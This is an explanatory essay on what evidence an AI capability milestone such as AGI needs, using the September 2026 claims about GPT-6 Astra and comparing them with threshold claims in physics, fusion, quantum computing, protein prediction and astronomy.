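# What makes an AI capability milestone a scientific threshold

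## Scores, demonstrations and threshold claims

A capability milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is the point at which a system gains an ability that people regard as a dividing line. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI as intelligent as a human being, although researchers disagree about the exact definition. People often announce milestones based on a test score or one striking result. In September 2026, two executives said, with different degrees of confidence, that AGI had arrived, and a dispute followed about what support such a claim needs.

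OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that day that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time", adding, "I think it might be about this model". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there".

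Brockman hedged on whether Astra is AGI. According to Fried, he left users to decide whether it meets the definition. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) quotes him as saying "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and reports that he said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once expected. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). In a pre-launch interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he would not settle on one system: "maybe it was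 the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model".

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, was blunter. On 6 September he wrote on X: "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team." His post also mentioned the about 100,000 Nvidia processors behind the model and the 400,000 to come. Brockman replied that "we're now moving into the AGI era", but added in brackets "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". The Japanese technology site ASCII.jp reproduced both posts in *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026).

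Four days later the AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of the two men's remarks. "Neither statement specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI", the review said. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes no claim of AGI and consists largely of test scores, customers' praise and examples of the model at work. The public therefore received several different kinds of statement about one model within a week, and could easily take the scores and examples as proof of the claims about AGI.

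### The terms

Learning to drive offers a parallel. Suppose a learner answers 46 of 50 questions correctly on a written test. On a quiet Sunday, a friend films her driving across town without a mistake. She later passes a road test and receives a licence. The 46 is a score, and the filmed trip is a demonstration. The licence reflects a judgement that she can drive safely enough on roads nobody has yet picked out for her.

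A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, rather than what it did on one occasion. If the conditions change, so does the capability being claimed. Some countries, for example, let people who passed their driving test in an automatic car drive only automatics, because driving an automatic is weak evidence that someone can drive with a clutch.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. One of the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch post is OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks require a model to operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on it, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%.

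The harness is the software around a model during a test that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. In the driving case it corresponds to the car, which may or may not have a reversing camera and a second brake pedal for an instructor. Changing the harness can change a result greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

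A demonstration is a reported success on one or a few tasks, usually chosen by those who report it. OpenAI showed reporters a video in which, according to Fried, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Forlini called the interaction in the video "seamless, albeit staged". A footnote to the launch post describes the post's clips of Astra as edited excerpts. Such editing is ordinary in a product launch and need not mislead viewers who treat the clip as a selected success.

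A threshold claim is a yes-or-no claim that a system has reached a stated level of a stated capability. "This person is fit to drive alone" is an example. Huang's "AGI has arrived" is also a yes-or-no claim, though he did not state the level. Brockman's "era" is harder to classify, because an era can begin gradually and a speaker can date its start to any of several models. His "I do think we're there" is closer to a yes-or-no claim, and he offered it as his personal view.

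### What each kind of statement asserts

A score is an average over things that have already happened. If a benchmark has *n* tasks and the system earns *s* points on each, between 0 and 1, then

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

and the statement is true or false of those *n* tasks alone. Spelled out in full, it is also longer than the number that people repeat. The 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 refers to the version of 8 August 2026, to the subset of tasks that work without internet access and to a scoring rule that gives partial credit. OpenAI also notes that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting, and that the test environment may produce slightly different output from the ChatGPT that customers use. None of this makes the figure wrong. It tells a reader what the figure is about.

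To get from there to a capability, someone has to argue that the tasks represent a much larger set. Even the learner's 46 out of 50, a simple case, leaves some doubt. Suppose the authority drew her 50 questions at random from a bank of thousands and set the pass mark at 43, or 86%. A standard statistical estimate would put her rate over the whole bank between about 81% and 97%, so she has passed, but there is still some chance that her knowledge of the whole bank falls below the pass mark. The inference is much harder for AGI, because there is no bank of everything a human mind can do from which to draw tasks at random. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high score can establish strong performance on a benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has entered "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". Greg Kamradt,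 president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, praised Astra's result on the test but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

A demonstration supports a weaker claim: that the system did the thing at least once. Failures on other attempts can't make that claim false. A demonstration is useful when people had thought the feat impossible, but it doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Suppose a learner driver completes only one drive in ten without a fault. If a friend films twenty drives, the chance of having at least one faultless drive to show is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

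Mathematics gives a cleaner example, because a correct proof stays correct however many failed attempts preceded it. OpenAI's launch post credits Astra with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the previous bound was 240. If the proof is correct, it establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show how often Astra would succeed on other unsolved problems or how much the people who worked with it contributed.

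Unlike a score or a demonstration, a threshold claim covers tasks that nobody has yet set. It is the claim that, under stated conditions, a system's success rate *p* across a whole domain is at or above a pass mark *c*. Nobody observes *p* directly. People infer it from scores, demonstrations and experience in use, and the inference can fail because the tasks were unrepresentative or because *c* was never fixed.

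The form of the claim also determines what would count against it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would not invalidate Astra's published scores. Whether they would refute "AGI has arrived" depends on how many failures, and of what kind, the level allows. Licensed drivers who stall or misjudge parking spaces keep their licences because the standard tolerates those errors, though it does not tolerate driving through a red light. Huang and Brockman gave no comparable rule, so neither the failures Walsh predicts nor the benchmark scores can settle whether their claim is true.

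### Four standards

The AGI Society named a definition, a test and an evidentiary threshold as the missing items. The test and the threshold together determine what observations would settle the matter, so it is simplest to treat them as a single standard, observable criteria, alongside an agreed definition. A claim that other scientists could accept must also hold up when measured a second time and under conditions the claimant did not choose, which makes four standards in total.

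The people who make a claim and the people who check it need to agree on which capability they mean and what level of it counts. Otherwise, two observers can accept every measurement of a system and still reach opposite conclusions, each correct by its own definition. People already disagree about AGI in this way, since AI systems reached it several years ago by some older definitions and still lack essential faculties by others, as Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Without an agreed definition, a speaker can also announce AGI's arrival more than once. Huang's post was his second such declaration of 2026, and in the earlier one he pointed to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

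Observable criteria turn the definition into a rule, written down before the results are seen, about which observations would count as crossing the threshold and which would not. Without such a rule, no result can refute the claim, because its supporters can treat any result as confirmation. Its critics can also keep moving the threshold further away. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman admired how Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, replaced the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with an operational test, in which a person tries to tell the machine from a human being in conversation.

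An evaluation is repeatable if the same team gets the same result again under the same conditions, and a different team gets it by following the stated method. If nobody can repeat a result, researchers can't tell whether it came from the capability or from a lucky run, a favourable harness or a scoring error.

The last standard is persistence outside curated demonstrations, meaning that the capability still shows when the claimant does not choose the tasks, users, conditions or time. A learner driver who picks the route and a quiet Sunday has not shown that they can cope with Monday traffic. Without evidence of persistence, a claim about what a system can do may rest on its best cases. Fried made this point about Astra on its launch day, writing that it remained to be seen how well the model could take on such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

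These four standards are a proposal that no scientific body has adopted as a set, and they need testing against thresholds that people already accept. The driving licence is a difficult case for them. An examiner watches a candidate on one short drive, on a route she may have practised, and the authorities issue the licence before anyone has seen how she drives in winter. Read strictly, the fourth standard would hold back nearly every licence at the moment of issue. Yet few people object to the practice, perhaps because the authorities know roughly what a pass predicts from long experience with earlier drivers, and because they can take a licence away again. The standards may therefore be too strict in some cases, or may need to vary with what is already known about the test and how serious a wrong verdict would be.

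## Thresholds that other sciences have accepted

Scientists may accept a threshold before it meets all four standards, as people do with a driving licence. We can check this against six cases. Scientists broadly accept four: the boiling point of water as a fixed point for thermometers, the discovery of the Higgs boson under the five-sigma rule, fusion ignition at a laboratory in California, and computer prediction of protein structures. Google's 2019 claim of quantum supremacy failed within a few years, and astronomers still dispute the definition of a planet that they adopted in 2006.

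### The boiling point of water

By the 1770s, makers of Fahrenheit thermometers agreed that melting ice should read 32° and boiling water 212°, but their instruments gave different readings. In 1776 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, appointed a committee to find out why. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society*, by Heberden, Planta and colleagues, compared thermometers by several makers and found that their boiling marks were up to 3¼°F apart.

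They blamed two causes above all. One was air pressure, because water boils at a higher temperature when the air presses harder on it. A rise in the barometer from 29.5 to 30.5 inches of mercury moved the boiling point by 1.59°F. The other was the mercury in the stem. A maker who dipped only the bulb into the water left the column above it in cooler air, where the mercury expanded less. Mercury expands by about 1/11,500 of its volume for each degree, so if a column 180 degrees long is 100°F cooler than the bulb, the thermometer reads low by

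180 × 100 / 11,500 ≈ 1.6°F

A maker could correct for both, but the temperature of boiling water also varied for reasons that nobody understood. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s with two boiling points, one at about 204°F where water "begins to boyle" and one at 212°F where it "boyles vehemently". Jean-André De Luc, a member of the committee, shook a flask of water for four weeks to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100°C in a metal vessel and at 101.2°C in a glass one. Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, doubted these reports, so he repeated the experiments. He saw differences of 3°C between vessels, and his own airless water reached 108 to 109°C.

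The committee avoided the problem by holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In a covered pot, with a loose tin plate over the chimney, steam gave almost the same reading however fast the water boiled and wherever the bulb sat. The committee therefore told makers to mark 212° in steam, with the barometer at 29.8 inches. It chose 29.8 for convenience, because the barometer often stands near that height, which would spare makers a correction, and because the resulting mark differed from De Luc's by a simple fraction of a degree on his scale.

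Readings in steam still differed from one day to the next, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree, and the committee admitted, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to". Its members also disagreed about why steam should be steadier than water. Henry Cavendish had a theory that De Luc did not believe, as Chang recounts on a companion page, the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*. Better evidence that steam was steadier came 65 years later, when François Marcet heated water above 105°C and found its steam only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C. Later in the century John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature if the air contains no dust, so the committee's fixed point had worked partly because ordinary air is dusty.

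The makers shared a definition but still disagreed by three degrees, because it left out the conditions. Once the committee stated the conditions, different people could reach the same mark without agreeing on a theory of boiling. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) sums up the argument of Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) in similar terms, saying that measurement can be an achievement before it becomes routine. The committee also considered how much precision each user needed. An error of 1.5°F at the boiling point shrinks to a quarter of a degree at 62°F, so it mattered to people measuring hot liquids but hardly affected those recording the weather.

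### Five sigma and the Higgs boson

Particle physicists usually find a new particle by counting. They sort collisions by the mass of whatever produced the debris, and a new particle appears as a bump, an excess of events at one mass over what known processes predict. Chance also produces bumps. Physicists measure a bump in units of sigma (σ), the standard deviation, which is the typical size of a random fluctuation, and by convention they reserve the word "discovery" for an excess of at least 5σ. If no new particle exists, the probability of an upward fluctuation that large is

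*p* = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million

Physicists calculate *p* on the assumption that there is no new particle, so *p* is not the probability that the discovery is false, as *Higgs in a box* (2022) points out.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the choice of 5σ to a 1968 survey in which the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld tried to explain why so many newly announced particles had later vanished. He estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A 4σ fluctuation has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so chance alone would produce about three a year. At 5σ, it would produce about one every 35 years.

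In 2012 two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider reported the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in the 1960s. ATLAS found an excess of 5.9σ and CMS found one of 5.0σ. These are local figures, which apply only to the mass where the excess appeared. Neither team knew the mass in advance, so both searched a range of masses, and a wider range makes it more likely that an excess will appear somewhere by chance. Correcting for this multiplied the ATLAS *p*-value by about 100, from 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and reduced the significance to 5.1σ. Any such correction puts the CMS figure below 5σ. Physicists still accepted the particle, partly because two separately built detectors, run by separate teams, showed an excess at about the same mass.

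Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argued against using one pass mark for every claim. He suggested 3σ for a process that established theory already predicts, 5σ for the Higgs boson and more than 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He also gave an example of how the figure can mislead. Suppose known processes predict 1 event, a new theory predicts 10, and the experiment counts 10. The excess is 5.2σ and the new theory fits perfectly. Now suppose the experiment runs ten times as long, so that the predictions become 10 and 100, and it counts 31. The excess over known processes is again about 5σ, but 31 is far short of 100. With the standard formula for random counts, the probability of 31 events under known processes, divided by their probability under the new theory, is

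(10/100)³¹ × *e*⁹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸

Known processes therefore account for the count a hundred million times better than the new theory does, although neither accounts for it well.

### A six-sigma result that was wrong

The five-sigma rule protects only against chance. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) notes that the significance figure is not designed to compensate for systematic errors, which come from faults in the equipment or the method. Lyons calculated that if systematic errors dominate a measurement and the team has underestimated them by half, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ.

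In September 2011 the team behind OPERA, a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 km away, were arriving 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would. CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011) gives the statistical uncertainty as 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty as 7.4. Combining them in the usual way gives

√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds, and 60.7 / 10.1 ≈ 6.0σ

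The team published the anomaly and asked other physicists to look for the mistake, according to CERN's account. It did not claim to have overturned relativity. In November it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, timed about 20 neutrinos and got the same answer. The shorter pulses removed any doubt about when each neutrino had left CERN, but they could not expose a fault in the timing system at the other end, which the team was still using.

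In the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) attribute the fault to a badly connected optical cable, which delayed the timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos seem early. A clock that ran slightly fast partly offset the error. Neither the statistics nor the repeat could reveal the problem, because the cable stayed loose from August 2008 to December 2011. All of the more than 15,000 neutrinos in the original analysis therefore carried the same delay, and averaging reduces random errors but not constant ones. After the corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 7 to 8 nanoseconds each, so their speed was consistent with that of light.

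Another team, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), had meanwhile tried and failed to reproduce the anomaly. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam*, they timed seven neutrinos at a neighbouring detector and found that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0 nanoseconds. ICARUS used the same satellite timing link to CERN as OPERA but its own fibre and read-out electronics. By June 2012, measurements from four detectors at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, were consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

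### Fusion ignition

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. In 1997, long before the laser was finished, a committee of the US National Research Council defined ignition for the facility as a gain above one, where

gain = fusion energy released / laser energy delivered to the target

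On 8 August 2021 a shot released 1.37 megajoules from 1.92 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 0.7, which did not meet the 1997 definition of ignition. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2022) nevertheless reported ignition under an older physical definition, by which a plasma ignites when fusion heats it faster than it loses heat. That definition is reasonable, and physicists had used versions of it since the 1950s. But the laboratory then tried several times to match the shot and reached at best about half its yield, because near ignition, small flaws in a capsule greatly change the energy released.

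The shot of 5 December 2022 met both definitions. It released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of about 1.5. The laboratory announced the result eight days later based on that one shot, and fusion scientists accepted it. Some later attempts fell short, but a shot in July 2023 released 3.88 megajoules from the same laser energy, and another in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of more than four.

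No other laboratory has reproduced the result, because none has a laser that can do it. Scientists accepted it anyway, partly because the claim was only that such a gain is possible, which one success is enough to show. The claim did not extend to generating electricity. The laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05 megajoules, so a power station would need a very different threshold.

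### Quantum supremacy

John Preskill, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in *Quantum Computing and the Entanglement Frontier* (2012) for the point at which quantum devices can perform tasks beyond the reach of ordinary digital computers. The task need not be useful. Arute, Arya and colleagues at Google claimed to have reached this point in *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* (2019). Their 53-qubit chip, Sycamore, ran random sequences of quantum operations and sampled the output a million times in about 200 seconds. They estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do the same.

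Before the paper appeared in print, IBM researchers replied that the Summit supercomputer could do the job in two and a half days, and more accurately, by storing intermediate results on disk. This was also an estimate, since IBM did not run the calculation. In 2022 Pan, Chen and Zhang ran one in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, as reported in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*. Two years later, in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao and colleagues used 1,432 graphics processors to produce samples faster than Sycamore had.

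None of this contradicts what Google measured. Sycamore did produce its million samples in 200 seconds. The trouble lay in the other half of the comparison, because the claim requires

quantum time < time of the best possible classical method

and nobody can observe the right-hand side. Researchers know only the best method anyone has found so far, which sets an upper limit on it. Each better algorithm lowers that limit, so a claim of this form can be well supported one year and false the next with no change to the quantum machine. Google has since made similar claims for larger processors, and these are open to the same kind of reply.

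### Protein structures at CASP

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists spent decades trying to compute the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 they have compared their methods every two years at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined or will soon determine, but have not yet published. Entrants receive only the sequences and submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing who made each prediction.

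The main score is an average of four percentages:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position lies within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured one, and the other three percentages use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considered a score of about 90 roughly competitive with laboratory methods. This was an informal guide, and the rules contained no pass mark for "solved".

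AlphaFold 2's result was good enough to arouse suspicion, so Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, set an extra challenge. He had been trying for about ten years to work out the structure of a protein from a heat-loving microbe. Nobody knew the structure, so DeepMind could not have copied it. AlphaFold 2's prediction allowed Lupas's group to interpret its old data, as Robert Service reported in *Science* at the time.

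In their report on the 2020 round, the organisers called the results a solution to the classical protein-folding problem "at least for single proteins" (Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2021). They did not extend the claim to complexes of several proteins, and predicting a chain's final shape does not explain how it folds into that shape. Use widened after DeepMind released the code in July 2021, and within another year its public database held more than 200 million predicted structures. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) then checked predictions against new experimental data. Many matched very closely, but some that AlphaFold had rated with high confidence were wrong in places, and the paper's title calls predictions "valuable hypotheses" that do not replace experiments.

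### The definition of a planet

In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body about the size of Pluto, and had to decide whether the Sun had ten planets, or perhaps dozens. On 24 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it failed the last test.

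The resolution did not specify how clear a neighbourhood must be. That year, in *What Is a Planet?*, Steven Soter proposed dividing a body's mass by the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone, with a threshold of 100. All eight planets score in the thousands or higher, while Pluto and Ceres, the largest asteroid, score below 1. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, but a threshold of 10 or 1,000 would produce the same list.

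The dispute has continued anyway, because both sides accept the same figures for Pluto's mass and orbit but disagree about how to define a planet. Metzger and colleagues (2022) argued in *Moons are planets* that planetary scientists get more use from a definition based on a body's geology, which would count Pluto and even large moons as planets. Others object that the official definition covers only bodies that orbit the Sun and so excludes the thousands of planets around other stars. Critics also complain that only a few hundred of the union's members voted, but a higher turnout would not have shown which definition was more useful.

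### What the accepted cases share

In all four accepted cases, skeptics could check the claim against the same observable quantity as the people who made it. The definitions were also narrower than the popular versions of the claims. Thermometer makers could agree on the steam point without a theory of heat, and the fusion result did not show that fusion could supply cheap electricity. More measurement did not settle disputes over the definitions themselves, as with ignition in 2021 and planets today.

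The other two standards, repeatability and persistence, were often met late. Fusion scientists accepted the result of a single shot that the same laboratory took seven months to match, and CASP's organisers gave their verdict before outsiders could run AlphaFold 2. In every case, most of the evidence of persistence came after acceptance. Scientists who had insisted on all four standards from the start would have rejected claims that turned out to be right. They would also have been slow to accept OPERA's result, which the same team had repeated and which only a different timing system could show to be wrong. Repeatability and persistence therefore work better as tests that a claim must keep passing than as conditions for taking it seriously, unless someone other than the claimant chooses the tasks from the beginning, as at CASP.

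The comparison with AI capability is weak in several ways. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the test, or replace the model a month later, whereas steam behaves the same whether or not someone is about to measure it. Temperature and energy have units and well-understood instruments, but it is much less clear that a test of general intelligence measures what its name suggests. A threshold claim about AI concerns a success rate, whereas the ignition result needed only one success.

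CASP is the closest precedent for an AI milestone, since AlphaFold 2 is itself an AI system. But laboratories keep supplying CASP with new proteins whose structures are unpublished, along with experimental results to score predictions against, and tests of AGI have no similar supply. Claims of "human-level" AI are more like claims of quantum supremacy because they depend on a comparison whose standard can shift. Human performance varies with who takes part and what tools they have. If people ever settle whether a model such as Astra counts as AGI by agreeing on how to use the word, as astronomers did with "planet" in Prague, their agreement won't change what the model can do.

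| Case | Agreed definition | Observable criteria | Repeatable evaluation | Persistence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point, 1777 | Yes, but without conditions until the committee set them | Yes: steam, closed pot, barometer at 29.8 inches | Yes, usually to within a quarter of a degree | Shown later, with Marcet's tests in 1842 | Accepted |
| Higgs boson, 2012 | Yes, a predicted particle | Yes, 5σ by convention | Yes, two detectors at one collider | Shown later, in further data | Accepted |
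| OPERA neutrinos, 2011 | Yes, the speed of light | Yes, passed at 6σ | Same team repeated it; other teams could not | No | Wrong |
| Fusion ignition, 2022 | Yes, from 1997, with a rival definition in use | Yes, gain above one | After seven months, at the same laboratory only | Partial: later shots succeeded, but not all | Accepted |
| Quantum supremacy, 2019 | Broadly | Partly: nobody can observe the best classical method | Yes for the quantum run | No, classical methods caught up | Lost for that task |
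| AlphaFold 2 at CASP, 2020 | Yes, for single proteins | Yes, though the pass mark was informal | Yes, once the code was public | Partly built in through blind targets, then shown in wide use | Accepted, with limits |
| Planet, 2006 | By vote, still disputed | Partly: "cleared" had no figure | Yes, the measurements are not in dispute | Does not apply to a naming rule | Official but contested |

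## Agreed definitions

People who argue about AGI don't agree on what kind of property they are discussing, whereas astronomers who argue about Pluto at least agree that they are classifying bodies by their physical properties. Some people use AGI to mean the ability to do paid work, some a full range of mental abilities, and others the ability to learn quickly. The confusion dates back to the term's origins. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The book that took Legg's term as its title put more emphasis than Gubrud did on learning to solve problems unknown to a system at its creation.

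### What a definition has to fix

The claim that a computer plays chess better than people do, for example, can be checked only once five things are defined: the unit of achievement (winning games, or finding the best move in set positions), the range of tasks (ordinary chess only, or also speed chess and unfamiliar variants), the comparison class (which people), the conditions (how much time and hardware the machine gets) and the level (winning most games, or nearly all). The choice of comparison class alone can change the date when the claim became true by decades. Programs were beating casual players long before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

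A claim of AGI leaves the same five items open. "Human" may mean the median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert in each field or the best person alive. The test conditions are also hard to define. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and comparing it with people who have the same instructions and access to outside tools. They concede that the result then depends on the harness, much as a person would count as more intelligent when using a calculator.

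### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a natural measure because jobs are a large part of why people care about AGI. But the charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. It also sets no date for the comparison. If machines made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller share of economically valuable work, so automating it would count for less toward meeting the definition. Some forecasters avoid this by fixing a year, for example by asking when AI could automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports a more basic criticism, that economic value is not a mental property; a machine can displace a worker simply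 because it is cheaper.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which replaces the single threshold with a grid of performance against generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the levels: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The level below these, "Emerging", covers systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Morris's team put ChatGPT and other language models of the time at this level. The Competent level best matches the usual idea of AGI.

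The grid is less precise than it looks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out that the proposal did not say which tasks to use, how many a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, or how to measure human performance for comparison. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

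Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since tried to fill these gaps. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. They have not yet profiled a real system this way because several faculties, including learning and attention, lack good private tests.

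They also set no official pass mark for AGI, though one of their example profiles, a system above the human median on all ten faculties, looks like a natural candidate. Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would be above the median on every one. The real share would be higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But even if scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only 1 person in 11 would meet it.

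Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 means AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

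| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

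Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which covers tasks such as summarising a story that the user shared the day before. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights make such a gap look minor, since a system that can retain nothing new loses only ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in mathematics can make up for an absence of memory. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 zero. The choice of mean affects how close to AGI a score of 57 seems, but it doesn't change the verdict, because AGI requires 100 and a system without memory cannot get past 90.

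The comparison group is also less clear than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that such people often have, not their combined knowledge. But their sample questions ask the test-taker to solve an integral, give the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, explain the role of Iran's Guardian Council and repeat a rhythm. Many graduates would miss at least one of these, so a score of 100 describes a composite of well-educated adults better than it describes any one of them.

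In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, rather than how well it performs. If two people pass the same Spanish exam, one after three years in Madrid and the other after three weeks with a textbook, the second counts as more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though they performed equally well. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. Critics reply that the puzzles may measure skill at that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet's definition also makes intelligence a matter of degree, so anyone who wants to decide whether a system is AGI has to choose the level that qualifies.

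### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra meets an informal standard that many people use, which is being better than a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Few such adults could help improve a bound on the gaps between prime numbers.

OpenAI's charter leaves it unclear whether the company has reached AGI, and its executives gave different assessments. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, *Time* reported about a week before Brockman's "AGI era" remark that Altman thought OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but expected an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way, though the charter provides no scale for measuring that progress.

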